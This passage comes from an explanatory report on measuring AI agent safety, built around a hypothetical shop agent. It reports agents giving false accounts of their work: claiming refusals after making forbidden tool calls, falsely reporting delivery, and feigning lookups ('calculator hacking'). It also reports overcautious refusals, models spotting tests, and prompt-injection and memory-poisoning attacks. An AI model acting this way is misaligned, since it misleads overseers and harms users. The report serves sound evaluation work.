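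Published benchmarks also differ in what they count. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of office agents, gives each task four sensitive entries and four that the agent needs to pass on. Its violation rates range from 15.8% to 50.9%, but its leakage rates are no higher than 26.7%. The violation rate presumably counts tasks with at least one leak, and the leakage rate counts individual entries. The benchmark also reports a conveyance rate for the necessary entries, because an agent that shared nothing would otherwise get a perfect score.

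Severity weights are one way to combine different leaks into a single score. AgentLeak's scheme gives a social security number or a diagnosis a weight of 1, a credit card number 0.95, a salary 0.8, and an e-mail address or phone number 0.5, then adds up the weights. The paper doesn't report the resulting scores, because its large test recorded only whether each route had leaked, not which fields. The weights are debatable, since they count two phone numbers as equal to one diagnosis.

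Adding up weighted leaks can also make many harmless leaks look worse than one serious leak. If a password has a weight of 1 and a harmless sentence from the agent's instructions has a weight of 0.01, a thousand such sentences score 10, ten times as much as the password. A smaller weight only raises the number of sentences needed to outscore the password. The shop would do better to report a separate count for each level of severity. OpenAI uses levels from 0 to 4 when it classifies the behaviour of its coding agents, and puts uploading potentially sensitive data to unapproved services at level 3. Such broad levels can still group different kinds of leak together, since that description covers both credentials and images.

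Leaks of hidden instructions are especially hard to grade because the instructions vary in their value to an attacker. Li and colleagues propose measuring how much the extracted text helps a later attack by subtracting the attack's success rate without the text from its success rate with it. By this measure, a leaked reminder to greet customers politely would score near zero, while a leaked description of the refund checks might score high.

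Many leaks are also incomplete. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) found that leaks from places other than an agent's memory were frequent but partial, and argues against counting only word-for-word copies. The judge in *PSM* accepts paraphrases, but it can still miss partial leaks because it counts a leak only if the extracted text preserves the full meaning of the instructions. If the shop's instructions contain 40 rules and a customer extracts only the voucher rule, the judge will record no leak, although that may be the only rule the customer wanted.

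How much of an item must leak to count should therefore depend on the item. Half of a long random password is of little use to anyone, but a burglar can use a street and house number without knowing the resident's name. For hidden instructions, the shop can list each confidential rule as a separate item.

### Leak or prompt injection?

Incident records can also misclassify leaks. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared a well-known ranking of security risks with 6,639 public incident reports. Three language models voted on which of 20 risks each report described, if any. Human checks suggested that 93% of the reports labelled as prompt injection were correctly labelled, but only 31% of those labelled "Hidden Context Exposure" were.

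The classifier did not reliably distinguish exposing hidden instructions from overriding them. Many incidents involve both, because attackers use the exposed instructions to write a better injection. The classifier could assign only one category to each incident, so some of the error comes from that restriction, and a more accurate model might not remove it.

Lambros and Wilson correct the counts with a statistical model that uses the classifier's precision and recall. In its simplest form, the correction is

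estimated true count = labelled count × precision ÷ recall.

Of every 100 reports labeled as exposure, about 31 are real. If the classifier also found only half of all real cases, a hypothetical figure, the estimated number of real cases would be about 62. Their model includes the uncertainty in both error rates. The order of the last four categories in the top ten, including hidden context exposure, is so uncertain that they do not rank those four.

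The shop can avoid most of this confusion by recording the attack and the outcome in separate fields, so nobody has to choose between them.

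## What changes when the agent takes actions?

Suppose a customer asks the kitchenware shop's agent for a refund that the shop's rules forbid. The agent calls the payment tool, which sends the money, and then replies that it is sorry but can't help. A judge that reads only the reply will record a refusal. It can also make the opposite mistake, recording a jailbreak when the agent reports a refund but no money moves.

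Agents make false reports like this even without an attacker. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that got an error when posting to a chat channel, sent the message to the chat program's built-in bot instead, and reported that they had delivered it to the right person.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often models refuse a request but also attempt a forbidden action. They gave six models forbidden requests in fields such as law and finance, with simulated tools, and checked both the tool calls and the final reply. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 gave a clean refusal in 266 runs, but in 211 of them (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of its clean refusals.

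These cases vary in seriousness. Many forbidden calls only looked up data, so an agent could open a record, realise that the request was improper and then refuse. The shop's agent can still protect a stranger whose record it has opened by refusing to read it out, but an apology after an improper refund comes too late to protect anyone. The shop should therefore count forbidden look-ups separately from actions that send or change something.

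Testing a model as a chatbot can't replace testing it as an agent. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on matched harmful requests, with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in a separate run with tools. The tool versions of the requests also named specific tools to use, so the wording may explain some of the gap.

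### Checking what the agent did

Evaluators have three main records to work from, and each has gaps.

| Record | Example at the shop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their contents | the agent asked the payment tool to send £40 | whether the payment went through |
| Logs kept by outside services | the payment company accepted the request | actions outside those services |
| Files, accounts and messages before and after | the customer's balance rose by £40 | data that the agent read without changing anything |

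*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) takes all its evidence from channels that the agent can't manipulate, so it doesn't use the agent's own account of its work.

A language-model judge can miss safety violations even when it sees a complete record of the agent's actions. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a judge the full transcript of each run, including every tool call, and even the source code of the grading program. The judge still missed 12 of 27 safety violations that simple rules had caught by matching the contents of tool calls. When it also received the service logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. With only 27 violations, the true miss rate could be between about 28% and 63%. Even so, the shop should use a program to check any rule that a program can check, such as "no voucher unless the parcel was late".

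Rules can also misclassify runs. Cartagena and Teixeira's rules flagged 3.8% of runs with legitimate requests, and 14.2% of those by DeepSeek V3.2. In one of these runs, DeepSeek needed to check only one setting but read out the entire configuration. This disclosure is arguably a real fault, though no attacker caused it.

Program checks and model judges can also disagree, and either can give the higher success rate. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested indirect prompt injection against 19 models that worked through a command line. On average, a model judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful and program checks counted 15.4%. For GPT-5.4, however, the judge counted 12.6% and the checks 19.6%. It is sensible to report both rates and to read the runs on which the judge and the checks disagree.

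### LITMUS

In *LITMUS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) judged what an agent said separately from what it did on a real operating system. They installed OpenClaw, a framework that lets a language model operate a computer, on a machine running Ubuntu Linux and asked it to do dangerous things, such as e-mailing a login token to an unknown address. One judge saw only the request and the final reply. Another saw the dialogue and the results of commands that inspected the machine. After each test, a program restored the system so that damage from one request wouldn't affect the next.

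The main test consists of 117 direct requests, with no jailbreak technique added, and each model got every request three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 40.64% of these high-risk operations, the lowest rate of the six models. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest, 71.51%. Sonnet's results break down as follows:

| | Operation carried out | Operation not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Reply reports success | 37.47% | 4.90% |
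| Reply doesn't report success | 3.17% | 54.46% |

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that judging text alone overstates safety is right for individual runs but wrong for the total. A text judge would have passed the 3.17% of runs in which the agent did the damage without reporting it. But it would also have counted the 4.90% in which the agent falsely claimed success, giving a total success rate of 37.47% + 4.90% = 42.37%, slightly more than the true figure. False claims of success were also at least as common as hidden actions for the other models on OpenClaw. With GPT-5.3-Codex on another framework, Hermes Agent, judging text alone would have given a success rate of 49.6% instead of 34.5%.

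A text-only rate can therefore be roughly right by luck, because false positives and false negatives cancel out. Anyone who used the text alone to decide which runs to investigate would still look into operations that never happened and miss some that did.

The 3.17% is uncertain. Human reviewers of 117 of Sonnet's runs disagreed with the text judge on 3.42% and with the system judge on 2.56%. A mistake by either judge usually makes the two judges disagree with each other, so judging errors could explain up to about six of the eight percentage points of mismatch between words and actions. Zhang and colleagues compare the mismatch only with the system judge's errors, which makes it look more certain than it is. The 40.64% is more reliable because it depends mainly on the system judge.

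The rate depends on the framework as well as the model. Moving from OpenClaw to Hermes Agent lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's rate from 58% to 34% but raised Qwen3.6-plus's from 56% to 76%. An operator can't assume that a rate measured in one framework will hold in another.

### When inability passes for safety

An agent that can't use the payment tool will never send a forbidden refund, and *ClawsBench* shows how much safer this kind of inability can make an agent look. Its 7,224 runs cover six models and four agent frameworks, with 44 tasks in simulated e-mail, chat, calendar and document services. Of these, 24 test safety, for example by giving the agent a chance to forward confidential figures. A program compares the services' databases before and after each run. Harmful actions get a negative score, doing nothing gets zero, and safe completion gets a score near one.

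Li, Choe and colleagues ran the agents with and without a guide to the services and a set of general working rules. The table shows results for two of the models on OpenClaw.

| Model | Guide and rules | Ordinary tasks completed | Safety tasks with a harmful action | Safety tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | 63% | 23% | 50% |
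| GPT-5.4 | no | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 53% | 7% | 41% |

Without the guide, Opus took no harmful actions, but the last column shows that it also did nothing useful. Its harmful-action rate was much higher with the guide, so comparing that rate alone would be misleading. With both aids, harmful-action rates ranged from 7% to 33% across all models and frameworks. GPT-5.4's 7% partly reflects excessive caution, because on OpenClaw it refused 39 runs after reading a warning that authentication was disabled. The gap between the two models is also uncertain, with 95% intervals of 8% to 40% for Opus and 0% to 15% for GPT-5.4.

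Other kinds of inability can also make an agent look safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in *INFUSE*, 3.2% according to the model judge, but only because its runs kept hitting a spending limit. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), training intended to make models refuse harmful requests also made two of them stop calling tools for harmless ones. *ClawsBench* reports that only one agent in all its runs explicitly recognised a prompt injection, and attributes the other cases of resistance to agents never reaching the planted text.

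One remedy is to count only runs in which the agent used a tool. Under a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira infer that Claude's advantage comes mainly from not using tools. But not using tools is often the right response to a forbidden request, and this measure excludes those refusals.

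Harmless requests help to distinguish an agent that refuses harmful tasks from one that uses tools less in general. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the small model Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those runs were unsafe. It also called tools on just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B, so part of its apparent safety came from lower tool use overall.

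The shop can build this comparison into its tests by pairing each forbidden task with a permitted twin that needs the same steps. For a forbidden refund, the twin is a refund that the customer is owed. The agent counts as able if it completes the twin and if, in the attack run, the tools work and the run doesn't hit a time or spending limit. Then

conditional failure rate = forbidden tasks completed ÷ runs in which the agent was able to complete the forbidden task.

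Refusals stay in the denominator because an agent that refuses may have been able to comply. Suppose the shop's payment tool often times out, and a new version of the agent fixes this.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Attack runs | 200 | 200 |
| Runs in which the agent was able | 120 | 190 |
| Forbidden tasks completed | 18 | 19 |
| Failures ÷ all runs | 9% | 9.5% |
| Failures ÷ runs in which the agent was able | 15% | 10% |

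The new version looks slightly worse by the usual rate, although it complies less often when it has the chance. The shop needs both figures, because the 9.5% describes how often attacks would succeed against the agent as it stands, while the conditional rate is a better guide to what will happen as the agent's tools become more reliable. The Singapore–Korea leak test used its "not applicable" label to deal with the same problem.

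### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect-injection attacks per query, and estimates an attack success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts. These two results seem hard to reconcile.

| | OpenAI's internal test | Gray Swan's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker | 1,810 curated attacks from Gray Swan's contests |
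| Unit | one query | one scenario, with 15 attempts |
| Success against GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| Success against GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% |

In the contests, people compete to hijack agents. In one that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, they succeeded against all 13 models.

Part of the difference comes from the units, because one success in 100 queries barely changes a per-query average but makes the whole scenario count as a success in a per-scenario rate.

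The rest has to come from the attacks or the test conditions. At the internal rate for Sol, the older model, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once 44% of the time, well above the 27.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark. At Astra's internal rate, the chance is the 3% calculated earlier, well below the benchmark's 8.5%. If some scenarios are easier to attack than others, the chance of at least one success is lower for the same average rate, which could account for Sol's result but not Astra's. An 8.5% chance over 15 independent attempts requires an average success rate of at least 0.6% per attempt, nearly three times Astra's internal rate.

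Training is a likely reason. OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to that attacker, and it extended the approach for Astra. From Sol to Astra, the success rate fell about eighteenfold on the internal test but only about threefold on Gray Swan's. This difference may mean that some of the new resistance is specific to GPT-Red's style of attack, though the two tests also use different scenarios. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on, so missing safeguards don't explain the higher figure.

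Both results can be correct, and both show a real improvement. For the shop, 8.5% is the more useful figure for judging the risk from an attacker who can place 15 orders, each with a different planted note.

### Steps, tasks and sessions

An agent's work can also be divided into steps, tasks and sessions. A step is one action, such as a tool call. A task is one job for a user, and a session is everything the agent does before it starts afresh. Suppose two agents each work through 100 sessions of 20 tasks, with ten steps per task, and each takes 20 harmful steps in total.

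| | Harmful steps | Tasks affected | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: one harmful step in each of 20 sessions | 0.1% | 1% | 20% |
| Agent 2: all 20 harmful steps in two tasks of one session | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |

An agent that slips occasionally and one hijacked by a single planted note can have the same step rate. Steps are still useful for finding where things went wrong. Tasks are the natural unit for measuring harm to customers, and counting by task also captures harm that no single step reveals. For example, the shop's agent may be allowed to save the customer list to a folder and to share that folder with a supplier, but doing both leaks the list.

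For a session of *n* steps, the chance of at least one harmful step is

1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *hₙ*),

where *hᵢ* is the chance that step *i* is harmful given that all earlier steps were safe. This formula doesn't require the steps to be independent. Replacing every *hᵢ* with one rate from a short test does require the risk to stay constant, and it may not. *ClawsBench* cites a case in which an agent lost its safety instructions when its software compressed a long history, and then deleted hundreds of e-mails.

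Suppose the risk of a harmful step is 0.02% at each of the first 100 steps and 0.18% at each of the next 100. A test that stops after 100 steps will find a harmful step in about 2% of runs. Extending that rate to 200 steps predicts about 4%, but about 18% of 200-step runs will contain a harmful step.

Longer tasks are not always riskier. In *INFUSE*, attacks tended to succeed more often against models that took more steps on ordinary tasks (a correlation of about 0.5), but for any single model, they were no more likely to succeed in longer runs. Each run tested only one malicious instruction, so extra steps didn't necessarily expose the model to more attacks. In *LITMUS*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out only 22% of requests that chained several harmful operations, perhaps because the chain made the purpose obvious. *ClawsBench*, however, found harmful actions about ten percentage points more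 often in tasks that involved several services, although those tasks may have been harder.

Sessions can also affect each other. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes attacks that write an instruction into the agent's memory, where it influences the next session. *LITMUS* restores the system after every test, which keeps the results independent but means the tests can't detect such failures. If the shop's agent remembers customers between conversations, some of its tests should run over several sessions without a reset, and each series should count as one trial.

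## How often do failures occur in ordinary use?

The kitchenware shop's agent sends 100,000 messages a month, too many for anyone to read. The simplest way to estimate how many contain a failure is to draw some at random, giving every message the same chance, and have people check those. Suppose employees check 3,000 and find three failures. The estimate is 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%, or about 100 messages in the month. Wilson's method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.03% to 0.29%, so the real number is plausibly between about 30 and 290.

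The interval is this wide because the sample contains only three failures. For rare failures, the margin of error is roughly 1.96/√*k* times the estimate, where *k* is the number of failures found. Getting within 20% requires about 100 failures, and at a rate of 0.1% the shop would have to check the whole month's output to find that many.

The shop also has to sample the same unit it wants to report. If it picks conversations at random and checks one message from each, messages from short conversations will be overrepresented, so the result won't be a rate per message.

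### When the sample contains no failures

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent messages contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. If the shop finds no failures in 3,000 messages, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%, so it could still be sending 100 bad messages a month.

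The rule assumes the messages are independent. If the 3,000 messages come from 300 conversations of ten messages each, and an agent that fails once tends to keep failing for the rest of the conversation, the shop has closer to 300 independent observations, which raises the bound to about 1%. The rule also assumes the checkers catch every failure. If they catch only 80%, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

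Failures are hardest to recognise when nobody knows what to look for. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that they would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and they accepted a 5% risk of missing at least one if there were up to ten such kinds. This gives an upper bound of about one in 35,000 conversations on how often any new kind occurs, since misbehaviour that common would appear about 20 times on average in the sample. The rule of three would have given a bound nearly seven times lower, because it requires only one occurrence for detection. The assumption that ten occurrences are always enough is hard to test.

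### Sampling more where failures are likely

Nearly all the messages checked in a uniform sample are harmless. Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, samples each group separately, and weights each group's failure rate by its share of traffic.

Suppose a filter flags 1% of the shop's messages as suspicious, and employees check 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged messages.

| | Share of traffic | Violations found | Rate in group | Contribution to prevalence |
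|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1% | 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 0.05% |
| Unflagged | 99% | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.099% |
| All traffic | 100% | | | about 0.15% |

Ignoring the weights and dividing 51 violations by 2,000 messages would give 2.55%, about 17 times too high.

A single unflagged message accounts for two thirds of the 0.15% estimate. The estimate would fall to 0.05% without that message and rise to 0.25% with one more like it. The 95% interval for the unflagged group alone runs from 0.02% to 0.56%, so the overall prevalence could be from about 0.07% to 0.6%.

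The even split is a poor design for this purpose. Its standard error is 0.099 percentage points, whereas 2,000 messages drawn from all traffic would have given 0.086. The most precise split would check only about 130 flagged messages and 1,870 unflagged ones, for a standard error of 0.075. The filter catches only a third of the violations, and most of the uncertainty lies in the traffic it lets through. Stratifying helps much more if the filter catches nearly everything. The shop can still read the 50 flagged violations to find out what is going wrong.

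### Pinterest's daily estimate

Pinterest goes further and gives every item its own chance of selection. Because Dobi and colleagues measure the share of views rather than of posts, a post that a million people saw counts for more than one that nobody opened. Each day the system draws a sample in which an item's chance is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from a separate model. A language model then labels the sampled items, and the system computes

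prevalence = Σ (*Vᵢ* × *Yᵢ* / *pᵢ*) ÷ Σ (*Vᵢ* / *pᵢ*),

where *Vᵢ* is the number of views, *Yᵢ* is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and *pᵢ* is the item's chance of selection. Dividing by *pᵢ* undoes the oversampling. An item with a risk score of 0.5 is 50 times as likely to enter the sample as an equally popular item with a score of 0.01, and it counts for a fiftieth as much.

The risk model affects which items are sampled but not which ones count as violations. If the model gets worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. The estimate is unbiased only if every item has some chance of being selected, so Pinterest adds a small constant to each score.

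In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. In a simulation, using the risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower. But when Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, the interval became nearly three times as wide as with the plain score, because the few violations with low scores then had very large weights. The shop's single unflagged violation is a problem for the same reason.

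Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each of these areas, enough to detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence. Labelling more items wouldn't always reduce the daily fluctuations, which Dobi and colleagues attribute in many areas more to ambiguous policy decisions and shifts in what people post than to sampling. The judge's errors need the corrections described earlier. Pinterest keeps its absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can't use them for comparison.

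Prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. If the same is true of the kitchenware shop, counting complaints would be a poor substitute for sampling.

### Why difficult prompts don't give a prevalence

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which were built around cases that earlier models handled badly, also oversample difficult conversations. Unlike with Pinterest's method, nobody knows how likely each conversation was to be selected, so the results can't be reweighted to correct for this.

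The early descriptions of the set were confusing. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI called the set more challenging but also "representative of production data". In later cards, it describes the set as representative of challenging examples.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) was the first to add estimates from representative traffic, as a pilot. For harassment, OpenAI reported that the next model, GPT-5.5, failed on 17.8% of the hard prompts and in an estimated 0.056% of ordinary conversation turns, a rate more than 300 times lower.

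Dividing hard-test results by 300 would not give the prevalence of other failures, though. These figures for GPT-5.4 come from Williams and colleagues:

| Category | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 real turns | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
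| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 11.4 | |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | |

Sexual content was the most common of these failures in real use, although GPT-5.4 did far worse on the hard prompts for harassment and violence. The hard test found no failures in the last two categories, but such failures still occurred in traffic.

Williams and colleagues also fitted a separate conversion from hard-test scores to real failure rates for each category, using data from three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, it predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 11.4. A perfect score on a test can't be used to estimate how often a model fails elsewhere.

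Even the estimates from representative traffic don't quite match what users experience, because they cover the model without OpenAI's filters and other safeguards, which the company expects to stop some of the bad output.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Sampling real traffic has an obvious limitation for a developer, which is that a new model has no traffic until after its release. OpenAI's replay method, mentioned earlier, gets round this by borrowing traffic from the previous model. OpenAI published it in June 2026 as Deployment Simulation, and it has five steps:

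1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the instructions for the judge, and count how many replies fall into each category. The share in each category is the forecast.
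5. After the release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour by having it continue conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2. They simulated only one reply, so the user never reacted to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't improve the estimates much.

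The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of failure, from hate and harassment to lying about the results of a tool.

### How good were the forecasts?

Of only 13 large changes, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 (92%) and hard prompts 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were in extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test could not predict any change. Without extremism, simulation got 9 of 10 right and hard prompts 7 of 10. With small changes included, the totals were 20 and 16 out of 27. Simulation does better on every count, but the 92% and 54% figures make the gap look more certain than it is.

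OpenAI reports that the forecasts of the rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

It takes much less work to forecast that the new model will fail exactly as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues recorded in advance their prediction that simulation would beat this baseline for GPT-5.4. Simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure but no better on average. Nine of the 20 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, which made a forecast of no change hard to improve on, and simulation came closer for only three of them. It came closer for eight of the 11 rates that changed more.

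A developer most needs to know about these larger changes. But the developer can't predict which rates will change, so it can't use simulation for those and last period's rates for the rest.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had looked something up. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Using the previous period's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been off by only a factor of about three.

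To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay itself, such as tools that behaved differently. Such differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

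OpenAI regards this as good news because a replay is easier to fix than a change in how people use the model. That seems right, but the forecast would still have been falsely reassuring about calculator hacking, a failure OpenAI already knew about and was tracking. Williams and colleagues themselves write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Improving the replay also makes old forecasts harder to check. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI forecast 56 harassing replies per 100,000 turns, and in the card for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast 8.6. Most of that drop probably comes from the change in method, because OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it simulated both models with the newer method. OpenAI also said that the method had changed too much for it to fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release,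 so the fifth step never took place for that release.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for sharing their transcripts. Three newer models each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

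| | Recent OpenAI traffic | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the forecast rate | factor of 1.75 | factor of 2.44 |

WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for ranking models roughly and spotting common failures, but it isn't enough to certify a failure rate.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which matters for failures such as knowingly inventing facts. When the judge couldn't see the reasoning, the average error for such failures rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models, because its users were talking to ChatGPT.

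WildChat would be a poor choice for the kitchenware shop because it contains general chat, with no order records or returns policy. The shop's own past conversations would be better. Before switching to a new model, the shop could have it answer a random sample of last month's customer messages, with the e-mail and payment tools disconnected.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which would make the measured rate a poor guide to real use. Williams and colleagues compared how recognisable three kinds of material were as tests, using GPT-5.2 throughout. A separate copy of the model read each finished conversation and judged whether it was a test. Other monitors searched the studied model's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test or was thinking about being graded or overseen.

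| | Real conversations | Simulated | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judges it to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |
| Model reasons that its alignment is being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 27% |

The near-perfect detection of conventional tests is less worrying than it looks, because the tests included maths competitions and coding exercises, and the copy relied mainly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The comparison didn't include OpenAI's hard prompts, which come from real conversations and so may be much harder to recognise as tests.

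Simulated conversations may be getting easier to recognise as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a reduction of 53%. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being evaluated, so expressed awareness doesn't explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness could have contributed.

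Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations, the opposite of the usual worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test.

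Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. The gap was also largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. An agent might, for instance, ignore a warning because it assumes the test is about finishing the job. A test can therefore overstate an agent's failure rate as well as understate it. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has begun to track the gap directly.

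### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat requires only text, but replaying an agent's work also requires its tools. If the shop's new agent replays a conversation from March and looks up an order, the order may have changed since then. If it decides to send a refund, the replay must not send real money. OpenAI has the same problem with coding agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Each call may depend on files and services that have since changed.

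Its solution is to have another language model play the part of the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions of OpenAI's own employees, with GPT-5.5 as the agent and GPT-5.4 as the simulated tools. They gave the tool simulator four aids:

- the record of the original session, so that it could return the same result to the same call
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
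- a database of earlier tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services.

They then showed a judge pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would choose wrongly half the time. It chose wrongly in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all four.

A convincing simulation can still produce the wrong failure rate, so it is more important to check whether the same model misbehaves equally often in simulated and real sessions. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real ones.

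The 49.5% is probably close to the best case. Williams and colleagues refined the simulator over eight rounds against this kind of judge, which was based on the same model as the simulator. In OpenAI's later tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated sessions won about 42% of the time. OpenAI also drew the 120,000 sessions only from those whose full code state it could recover, and its employees may use agents differently than its customers do. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about its internal use.

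### What a traffic sample misses

A random sample represents only the traffic it was drawn from. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Their ChatGPT forecasts also exclude the API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. An agent like the kitchenware shop's would normally run on the API, so these forecasts don't describe the kind of traffic it gets.

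Use also changes over time. For the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that failure rates varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, though some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt. If the shop samples only a quiet week in February, it will learn little about the weeks before Christmas, when parcels are late and customers are angry. Sampling throughout the year would help account for seasonal changes, but not for the effects of a new tool that no customer has used yet.

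Failures that the judge doesn't detect are missing from every estimate, however large the sample. In repeated runs on 21 known examples, OpenAI's monitor for coding agents gave the right severity to 97.6% of serious cases but caught only 69% of borderline ones. To test the monitor on unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed the description of each known kind from its instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, although it gave 95% at least the next level down. Since OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases rated serious, they could easily overlook a new kind of failure at first.

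Persistent attackers are the hardest to catch by random sampling, because there are few of them and they need to succeed only once. Suppose one person sends the shop's agent 200 messages in a month, and a single reply gives away the customer list. A random sample of 3,000 of the month's 100,000 messages would include about six from that person, probably all refused, and would have a 97% chance of missing the one that led to the leak. Replaying the conversation with a new model wouldn't show whether the attacker could succeed against it, because the attacker chose each message in response to the old model's replies.

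## Why is it hard to sample adversarial inputs?

The kitchenware shop can estimate how often its agent fails in ordinary use by sampling last month's messages at random. This doesn't work for attacks, because the shop needs to know about next month's attacks, and people will choose the ones they think are likely to work. Attackers reword requests that the agent refuses. When a request gets them a voucher, they may post it on a forum, where others copy it until the shop blocks it and they look for a new one. The attacks therefore depend on how the agent has responded so far, so there is no stable population to sample.

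The threat model of Chouldechova and colleagues calls for a distribution of attack goals, but nobody knows what that distribution will be next month.

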